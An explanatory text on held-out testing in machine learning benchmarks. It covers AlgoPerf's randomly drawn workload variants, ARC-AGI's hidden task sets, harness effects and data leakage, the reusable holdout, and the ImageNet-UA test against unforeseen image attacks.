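Metz and colleagues chose most of VeLO's tests themselves, whereas the organisers choose the tests in AlgoPerf, a public competition for learned and hand-designed training algorithms. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out its rules. Each task, called a workload, is to train a given network on a given dataset to a target score, and the measure is the time this takes on fixed hardware. The eight workloads cover predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing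 MRI scans, translation, predicting the properties of molecules, and two networks each for image classification and speech recognition.

All eight workloads are public, so developers can tune for them. The rules forbid a submission from identifying a workload, for instance from the shapes of its weight matrices, and looking up the best settings for it. But in the original design, a submission could get much the same benefit without identifying the workload. It could try 20 settings on every workload and count the fastest, so those 20 could have included the best setting for each of the eight.

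To discourage this, Dahl and colleagues designed three variants of each workload, which change details such as the activation function (the non-linear function applied inside each layer) or the scale of the initial weights. The organisers draw one variant per workload at random after all submissions are frozen. Submitters know all 24 variants, but neither they nor the organisers know which will count until the draw.

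A useful variant has to resemble changes that practitioners make, remain trainable within the time budget, and differ enough from the original to require different settings. Dahl and colleagues checked the last condition as follows:

1. Train the original and the variant with the same 200 settings of NAdamW.
2. Take the best setting on the original and count how many others beat it on the variant.
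3. Take the best setting on the variant and count how many others beat it on the original.

If both counts are large, an algorithm tuned only for the original is likely to do badly on the variant. Such variants were surprisingly hard to find, because many changes made a workload harder without changing which settings worked best. For ResNet-50, an image network, and Conformer, a speech network, the designers settled for variants with a different best learning rate. They had hoped to draw from a very large set of variants but found it too laborious to build one.

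The score compares each submission with the fastest one. If r is a submission's time on a workload divided by the fastest time, then

score = average over workloads of (4 − r)/3

A workload counts as zero if the submission misses the target or if r exceeds 4. It also counts as zero if the submission fails on the variant, either by missing the variant's target or by taking more than four times as long as the fastest submission there. Doing well on the variant does not raise the score. For example, if a submission takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest on one of the eight workloads, that workload adds (2.5/3)/8, or about 0.10, to its score, but adds nothing if the submission fails on the variant.

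### Which submissions held up

Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report the first competition in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. To save computation, the organisers cut the number of settings per workload from 20 to five, which also left too few for a separate best setting on each of the eight workloads. They drew six held-out variants, one per dataset instead of one per workload. The draw gave a ResNet-50 variant for images and a Conformer variant for speech, so the other image and speech networks had no held-out check.

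Distributed Shampoo, which adjusts whole groups of weights together whereas Adam scales each weight separately, won the track that allowed five settings. It trained about 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline and lost no points on the variants. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track, which allowed no outside tuning, beating that track's baseline by 8%. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, and the schedule-free version removes the usual schedule for lowering the learning rate. It also lost no points on the variants, although it missed the target on both ResNet-50 and its variant.

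The molecule workload caused the most trouble. The table gives times for six of the 11 entries in the five-setting track, as a fraction of the time budget.

| Submission | Original | Variant | Original counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPR Adaptive | 0.12 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Distributed Shampoo | 0.18 | 0.19 | Yes |
| LAWA Queue | 0.25 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 0.29 | 0.61 | No |
| Generalized Adam | 0.31 | 0.64 | No |
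| Baseline (NAdamW) | 0.42 | 0.68 | No |

The variant changed the number and width of the layers and the type of normalisation. The top three took about as long as before, while Schedule-Free AdamW and Generalized Adam needed twice the time. All six reached the variant's target within the budget. The bottom three lost their points because CASPR Adaptive finished in 0.12 of the budget, which put the cut-off at 0.48. Without CASPR Adaptive, the next-fastest time of 0.19 would have put the cut-off at 0.76, and all three would have kept their points.

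Across both tracks, failures on variants cancelled nine otherwise valid results. In eight cases, the submission reached the variant's target but took more than four times as long as the fastest submission. In the ninth, CASPR Adaptive stopped with an error on the translation variant. The penalty was therefore applied for relative slowness far more often than for outright failure to generalise.

A variant could also be easier than the original workload. Only one submission in the five-setting track reliably reached the target on ResNet-50, but five reached the target on its variant, which was slightly easier (an error rate of 23.5% against 22.6%). A generalisation gap calculated from these results would be negative because of the easier target rather than anything about the algorithms.

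The self-tuning track included two versions of a learned optimiser, Sinv6. Each earned points on three of the eight workloads, compared with seven for Schedule-Free AdamW. On translation, both took about twice as long as the winner or longer. Like VeLO, Sinv6 had been trained on tasks much smaller than the test workloads, which may explain its results, though its design could also be at fault.

### What a draw after the freeze prevents

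Once the code is frozen, nobody can adjust it to the drawn tasks or pick the version that happens to do best on them. Because the draw is random, organisers also can't favour a submission by choosing tasks that suit it. This matters when organisers also compete, as some AlgoPerf organisers did.

Because the variants are published, however, a team could tune one list of settings on all 24 variants and the eight originals before the deadline. Dahl and colleagues accept this, reasoning that an algorithm tuned for 32 workloads will be more robust than one tuned for eight. That is probably true, but the variants then serve as validation tasks, and drawing from them after the deadline only determines which ones are scored.

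A small draw can also miss faults. A submission that fails one of the three translation variants and handles the other two has a two in three chance of avoiding the penalty. For the image networks, the organisers drew one variant out of six, so a submission that failed only one variant would have a five in six chance of avoiding it.

A larger or secret family of variants would be harder to prepare for, but a draw from it would still test only in-distribution generalisation. AlgoPerf's variants keep the dataset, the goal and roughly the size of the original network, so none of them would have exposed VeLO's difficulties with larger models or with reinforcement learning. The competition also differs from practice, as Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge, because users of a new training algorithm aren't told what score is achievable or how long training should take.

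When the organisers recalculated the scores without the variants, only two submissions, CASPR Adaptive and Amos, swapped places. The variants may still have helped, because submitters knew about them and may have built more robust algorithms as a result, but there was no parallel competition without variants to test this. Kasimbeg and colleagues nevertheless recommend dropping them, because the variants took a great deal of computation and engineering, and the organisers could not prepare the held-out workloads until the submissions were frozen. They think one or two extra public workloads would bring similar benefits. These would add breadth, but developers could also tune for them.

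The next round followed this advice. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 self-tuning submissions on nine public workloads, the ninth being a language model. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching six of the nine targets. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its settings introduced that average gradually over 500,000 steps, but no workload ran for much more than 113,000, so the average was barely used and the submission was in effect well-tuned AdamW.

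The same study measured how much slower an algorithm is when it must use one setting for every workload. It tested 100 settings of each algorithm on all nine workloads and scored speed as the time budget divided by the time to reach the target. With the best setting for each workload, Muon, a recent algorithm that processes whole weight matrices, averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With the best single setting for all nine, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. As in DomainBed, the winner depends on how much tuning the test allows. The single setting was also chosen as the best of 100 on these same nine workloads, so its score probably overestimates how well it would do on a tenth.

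### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Under a reinforcement learning rule, the agent usually predicts something, typically its future reward, and uses the prediction to improve its behaviour. An earlier paper, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had proposed learning both what to predict and how to learn from it. Oh and colleagues report that their rule's predictions capture features of upcoming events that standard rules don't represent, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices will soon be.

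One version of the rule, Disco57, was developed on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. According to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article, it scored 13.86 on Atari, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules. This score is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, so it gives little information about the games on which the rule does worst. It is also a score on the training tasks.

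The evidence that Disco57 generalises comes from suites that played no part in its development. The rule worked on Procgen, the survival game Crafter and NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Holding out whole suites is a much stronger test than AlgoPerf's variants, because the new games differ from Atari in their goals and rules as well as in small details. However, the researchers chose the held-out suites, which were public and well known, so the test lacks the safeguard of AlgoPerf's random draw.

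Another version, Disco103, was learned from a larger and more varied set of environments and performed better still. This suggests that breadth helps a learned rule, as it helped FLAN on language tasks. As with FLAN, however, the number of environments rose together with their variety, so the improvement may not be due to variety alone. Any environment added for Disco103 also stops being a held-out task for it, so its scores on an old test suite are comparable with Disco57's only if neither training set included that suite.

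### Tests for agents that write algorithms

VeLO and Disco57 store their learned rules in the weights of a network. Language-model agents can instead write a new training algorithm as code, run it, and revise it. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most benchmarks for such agents test an algorithm on the same datasets the agent used to develop it. The paper's task generator, DiscoGen, uses different datasets for development and testing. In one example, the agent writes the loss function and network design for a reinforcement learning method and can experiment on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The final score comes from a robot-arm task and another game, Craftax. DiscoGen creates the test code only after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot find it among its files.

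The generator covers 14 fields of machine learning and about 99 billion tasks. Most of this number comes from combining the same parts. In a field with d datasets and m editable parts of the algorithm, the number of tasks is proportional to

(2ᵐ − 1) × (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

The left bracket is the number of ways to choose which parts the agent must write. The right bracket is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one for development and one for testing. For image classification, four parts and nine datasets give 15 × 18,660 combinations, and three kinds of score and two starting points raise the total to about 1.7 million. These combinations all share the same nine datasets, just as mini-ImageNet's millions of tasks share 100 classes. Multi-agent reinforcement learning accounts for 98% of the 99 billion, so Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing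 the field first and then a task within it.

They tested agents based on three open language models against standard human-designed code. The agents often failed to produce working code. The best, using DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded in 65.7% of attempts. One common cause of failure was code that worked only on the development datasets, for instance because the agent had hard-coded the dimensions of their data. This overfitting is visible in the code, and a benchmark without separate test datasets would not have revealed it.

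The scores are a weaker sign of the same problem. Goldie and colleagues use Elo ratings, which turn pairwise wins and losses into points. The human-designed code rose from 1129 points on the development datasets to 1144 on the test datasets, while the DeepSeek agent fell from 1031 to 998. But the 95% intervals overlap in both cases, and another agent gained 39 points.

Goldie and colleagues also examined whether tuning an agent on more tasks improves it. They had another language model revise the DeepSeek agent's prompt 30 times, using between one and 30 different tasks, and excluded some fields from the process. The table gives the agent's Elo ratings with each resulting prompt.

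| Tasks used for tuning | Fields in tuning, development datasets | Fields in tuning, test datasets | Held-out fields, test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

The ratings rise with every increase in the number of tuning tasks on the test datasets but fluctuate on the development datasets, so someone who looked only at the development results would have picked the prompt tuned on five tasks. In the held-out fields, going from one task to 30 raises the rating by 41 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that the 30-task prompt would win about 56% of comparisons with the one-task prompt. The 95% intervals for one task (954 to 1011) and 30 tasks (995 to 1052) overlap, so the benefit for unfamiliar fields is plausible but uncertain.

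## ARC-AGI: hidden tasks, repeated use and leakage

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether an AI system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle or game. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs them, keeps the test tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. AlgoPerf's organisers, by contrast, published every variant and kept only the draw secret until submissions closed. But the Foundation uses the same hidden tasks many times, and developers can practise on similar ones, so rising scores may overstate how much better systems have become at learning new rules.

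### Three editions with the same starting knowledge

The first edition, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a simple task, the rule might be that objects fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the knowledge that tasks may assume, including object persistence, counting and simple geometry such as symmetry. The tasks share this knowledge as their common structure, but the designers intend each task to need its own rule, so that memorising old rules doesn't help.

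ARC-AGI only partly achieved that aim. In the first competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly through brute-force search over possible programs. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in a task. In one example, the test-taker must crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape.

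ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and receives no instructions, so it must work out the controls and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the design rules. Games use no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Random play should solve a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.

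The designers also tested whether two games were different enough by checking whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If each solution takes 100 lines, a joint program of 100 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too similar. Few of the benchmarks in earlier sections check breadth this explicitly.

Human testing shows that the tasks are solvable. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate environments, with ten people on each. The designers considered an environment only if at least two people completed every level on their first encounter, and they included 135 in the benchmark. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" therefore reflects how the environments were selected, and doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. On ARC-AGI-2, where the designers also required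 two solvers per task, people succeeded in 75% of attempts, averaged across tasks.

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. If a reference human needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, then

level score = [ min(1.15, h/a) ]²

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore not a success rate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

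### Public, semi-private and private sets

Anyone can download the public tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation shares the private tasks only with a few trusted partners and uses them to decide the ARC Prize competition, in which teams submit code. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which it has to send to the developers' servers because the models run there. Its testing policy requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it keeps web search off because a search query could reveal a task. The Foundation acknowledges that some leakage is still possible.

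ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks and 100 in each hidden set, and ARC-AGI-2 has 120 in each hidden set. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private and 55 private environments but only 25 public ones, because its designers want the public set to demonstrate the format rather than serve as training data.

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the evaluation sets differed by no more than one percentage point. They put newly written tasks mainly in the hidden sets and left previously published tasks public. The sets are therefore about equally hard for people, but a model that has trained on the older tasks may still score higher on the public set.

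For ARC-AGI-3, the designers deliberately chose hidden environments that differ from the public ones and share few mechanics with them. This makes the hidden set an out-of-distribution test for anyone who trains on the public games. It is unclear whether the hidden or public set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private environments as significantly harder, but according to the testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the first description.

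The disagreement matters because ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage. ARC Prize reasons that models have more opportunity to overfit public tasks, so a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. Interpreting the gap requires knowing how large it would be without leakage. The gap also narrows, even without leakage, when a model approaches 100% on both sets.

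### How fast the scores rose

The best ARC-AGI-2 score by a commercial model rose from 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that December, according to ARC Prize. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to saturation within eight months. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In the five-level example, an agent could earn about that much by completing the first level of one game in every 13 and nothing else. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives 0.25% for the same model, a score from before the Foundation revised its scoring and made the human reference less demanding. Later models did no better at first, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that models sometimes mistook an environment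 for another game, or solved a level without learning how the game worked.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November.

The table shows percentage scores on all three editions. It includes several models that did well on the puzzles but not on the games.

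| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
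| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Inkling 2 Small solves four fifths of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The score for o3 dropped similarly between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though the two editions share a format. High scores on one edition's hidden tasks have therefore been poor predictors of scores on the next. Harnesses may explain some of the differences in ARC-AGI-3 scores, because they can change a score by tens of points.

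### What the harness changes

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives all developers the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests and summarises the history when it grows too long. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

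| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scores 96.7% even at the lowest effort, well above its best score on the Standard harness. Apparently, it could work out the games, but on the Standard harness it lost much of what it had learned from one move to the next. The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model writes useful notes to itself.

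The choice of environments adds uncertainty. For 55 environments drawn at random, the 95% interval around 62.7% would be about ±13 points if each scored either 0 or 100%, and narrower with partial scores. Each entry is also a single run, which may be why Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

*ARC-AGI-3* argued at launch that a future general AI should not need "task-specific external handholding" and that official scores should use no harness. OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and summaries, as in OpenAI's own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings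 that customers use.

ARC Prize has since accepted much of this argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark, but considers general settings available to every customer fair if developers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the Standard harness, which it treats as the like-for-like comparison between models, and the Provider Adapter, which it treats as a measure of how well a model performs with its own developer's tools.

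Chollet's distinction is useful for held-out tests in general, because a harness written by someone who has studied the tasks can leak information about them, whereas a general memory feature cannot. An experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the concern imperfectly. Researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the full public set. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. The paper presents this as a failure to transfer from seen to unseen games, but neither game is among the three it lists as used to build the harnesses. The result shows that the harness's benefit varied enormously even between games it was not designed for.

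Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same kind of harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2% also compares results from different sets of games, since Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones.

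### Practice on similar tasks

A model can improve on hidden tasks without seeing any of them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model generate puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Millions of repetitions would cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that few hidden ones would require a new idea.

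Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that something like this has happened with the first two editions, by accident or on purpose. ARC files store each colour as a number. When the team tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that ARC data appeared in its training. It doesn't show how much the data raised the model's score, which Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure.

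A model that solves the hidden puzzles after such practice is generalising within a distribution, since the puzzles are still new to it, as a CoinRun agent does when it succeeds on new levels after training on thousands of others. This success supports the claim that the model can solve ARC puzzles, but gives much less support to the claim ARC-AGI was built to test, that a system can learn efficiently in a domain nobody prepared it for.

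ARC Prize has not always treated benchmark-specific training the same way. The public training set exists partly so that developers can train on it. An early version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. Chollet said that it had trained on this set but still credited it with "novel task adaptation ability" (quoted in Willison, 2024). For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation says it will discount improvements that come from preparing specifically for the benchmark, including training on synthetic tasks that resemble it. It cannot easily enforce this, because developers rarely disclose their training data in enough detail.

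An independent test can help separate practice from broader ability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's record on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. On Witness, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with two other models, and improved on its predecessor Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the genre. Anthropic hasn't explained the ARC-AGI-3 improvement, and two games are little evidence about its cause, but the comparison suggests that the ARC-AGI-3 result overstated the improvement on interactive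 puzzles in general.

### How repeated use inflates the best score

Even without practice or leaks, a hidden test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between many methods. Suppose 150 methods each have a true pass rate of 50%, and each takes the same test of 100 tasks. If passes are independent, a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

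The largest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean. The best method will therefore score about 2.65 × 5 = 13 points too high, and someone who looks only at the winner will see roughly 63%. On a fresh set of tasks, its expected score is 50% again. (A later section describes a search over about 150 safety methods.)

| Tasks | Equally good methods | Average excess of the best score |
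|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 points |
| 100 | 150 | 13 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 150 | 4 points |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.9 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of methods and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. It is also smaller when methods succeed and fail on the same tasks. If every method passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls to 3 points and the excess from 150 methods falls to 8 points.

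Chollet and colleagues estimate that the four ARC-AGI-1 competitions between 2020 and 2024 disclosed about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The entries were neither equally good nor independent, so the 19 points in the table are not an estimate of the actual inflation. But teams could also change a method, see whether the score rose, and change it again, which gradually fits the method to those 100 tasks in a way that picking the best of a fixed list does not.

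For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation separated feedback from final scoring. During the 2025 competition, teams received leaderboard scores on the semi-private tasks, and the private tasks decided the result. A lucky score on the semi-private tasks therefore gave no advantage on the private ones. Some selection bias remains because the winning score is the highest of many teams' scores on the private tasks.

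### A holdout that limits what each answer reveals

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed a way to let developers query the same hidden data many times. The developer has a training set and the organiser keeps a hidden set from the same distribution, called the holdout. The procedure works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for how many times the holdout may reveal a score.
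2. The developer submits a method, and the organiser computes its score on both sets.
3. The organiser adds a little random noise to the threshold and compares it with the difference between the two scores.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the organiser reports the training score, which the developer already knows.
5. If the difference is above it, the organiser reports the holdout score with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
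6. When the budget runs out, the organiser retires the holdout.

Suppose a method scores 82% in training and 80% on the holdout. The developer usually sees 82%, and so learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the next version scores 90% in training and 81% on the holdout, the developer sees a figure near 81% and learns that this version overfits.

The noise hides the influence of any single hidden example, so the developer cannot adjust a method to suit particular examples. This idea comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without revealing anything about individuals. Only answers that expose overfitting use up the budget, so a holdout can support a very large number of queries if few of them reveal overfitting.

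Dwork and colleagues tested the procedure on data with random labels, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst selected, from 10,000 features, those that predicted the labels in both the training set and the holdout. When the analyst could consult an ordinary holdout freely, its classifier scored above 60% on that holdout. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

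This method would be hard to use on ARC-AGI. On a test of 100 tasks, each task is worth one percentage point, so noise large enough to hide the result on a single task would also hide many real improvements. The method also relies on training and hidden tasks coming from the same distribution. On ARC-AGI-3, they differ by design, so a large gap between training and hidden scores would often reflect the change in tasks, and the budget would soon run out.

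### Evidence from rebuilt test sets

The damage from repeated use can be smaller than these arguments suggest. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the public ImageNet test images for years before Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

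The models kept almost the same ranking on the new images, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were somewhat harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a bias in how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the two sets. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

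ImageNet's old test had 50,000 images, so by the earlier calculation even the best of 10,000 equally good methods would gain less than one point by luck. The ImageNet result therefore offers little reassurance about a test with 100 tasks. A rough check is possible for ARC-AGI-1 because the Foundation added a semi-private set in 2024, after years of competition on the private one. The winning program from 2020 scored 20% on the private tasks and 17.0% on the semi-private ones, and the winner of the 2024 competition scored 53.5% and 56.0%. With 100 tasks in each set, differences this small could be chance, but neither program's score fell sharply on the newer tasks.

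### Leakage through pre-training

With language models, test data can also leak through pre-training, which the reusable holdout doesn't address. Developers pre-train these models on enormous amounts of internet text, which can include test questions, published answers and discussions of both. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. A model may then recall all or part of an answer, and its score would not distinguish this from reasoning.

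In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured a likely case of leakage involving SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model must repair faults in real software projects. They gave models the written description of a fault without the project's code and asked which file needed changing. The best model named the right file for up to 76% of the benchmark's tasks. On tasks from projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. Some file names are easy to guess from a description, so the second figure is well above zero. The 23-point difference suggests that models remembered the benchmark's projects, although the other projects may also have had less predictable file names.

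Private tasks are the most direct defence. They keep questions off the internet but make the test hard for outsiders to examine. For instance, only people with access can determine whether ARC-AGI-3's public or semi-private games are harder. New tasks are another defence, and the Foundation aims to release a new edition roughly every year. Drawing tasks after developers freeze their methods, as AlgoPerf does, gives similar protection if the tasks are also new.

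Testers can also use tasks that appeared after the model's training data ended. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, found strong signs in 2025 that models had already seen problems from a well-known 2024 contest. In a more informal example cited by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The release date rules out memories of that game, but the model may still have learned much of the strategy from the game's predecessor and many similar older games.

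## Unforeseen attacks: testing defences on attack types they were not trained on

Developers build a defence against the attacks they know about, but after release someone will try another kind. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, point out that researchers mostly test image classifiers on the same kind of attack they used in training. A defence can score well on such an in-distribution test and still fail against other attacks.

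Testers can instead treat each kind of attack as a task and hold some kinds out of training. Because a defence that blocks everything would pass any such test, they also need to measure how much the defence worsens performance on harmless inputs. This is the false refusal rate for a language model (the share of harmless requests it refuses) and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images for an image classifier.

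### Six attacks kept for testing

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image so that the classifier names the wrong object, although a person would still recognise the right one. In adversarial training, the standard defence, developers attack the training images and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Most of this research sets a single numerical limit on how much the attacker can change an image. An L∞ limit caps the change to any one colour value, and an L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

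Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to test whether defences trained on these two kinds of attack work on others. It tests defences on six attacks, and developers may train on any attack except these. Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters its compressed form, Fog and Snow imitate weather, and Gabor covers the image with a textured pattern. The sixth, L1, limits the sum of all changes, so it is fairly similar to the training attacks. The team created JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor because few existing attacks outside the usual limits were strong, fast and usable on ordinary photographs.

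Comparing scores across attacks requires a common scale of strength, because a fog setting of 8 is not comparable to a warp setting of 8. Testing with a weak version of an attack can also make a defence look better than it is. One classifier trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist mild warping but failed when the warping was stronger.

Kang and colleagues therefore measure each attack by how well a specialised defence copes with it. Let ATA(A, ε) be the best accuracy against attack A at strength ε that any classifier reaches after adversarial training on A itself. For each attack, they doubled the strength repeatedly, from a level that barely affects a specialised classifier to one that pushes its accuracy below 25% or confuses people. They then picked the six strengths at which the specialised accuracies came closest to those for the L∞ attack. A defence's score against A is

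UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of ATA at the six strengths)

If a defence's six accuracies add up to 250 and those of the specialised classifiers add up to 400, the defence's score is 62.5. A score of 100 means the defence does as well as classifiers trained on that attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six test attacks.

### Better on one attack, worse on the rest

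Kang and colleagues trained 48 classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each against one of eight attacks (the six test attacks plus L∞ and L2), and also tried some combinations. The table shows a selection. Strengths for L∞ and L2 are in different units.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against L∞ | Score on the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
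| L∞, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, strength 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞ (8) and L2 (2,400) together | 76.5 | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Training transfers to some extent, since every defended classifier beats the undefended one on the held-out attacks. But a developer who tested only against L∞ would choose strength 16 over strength 4, gaining 17 points on the known attack while losing about five points on the held-out attacks and nine points of accuracy on unaltered images. As in DomainBed, selecting a version using validation data from the training distribution leads to the wrong choice.

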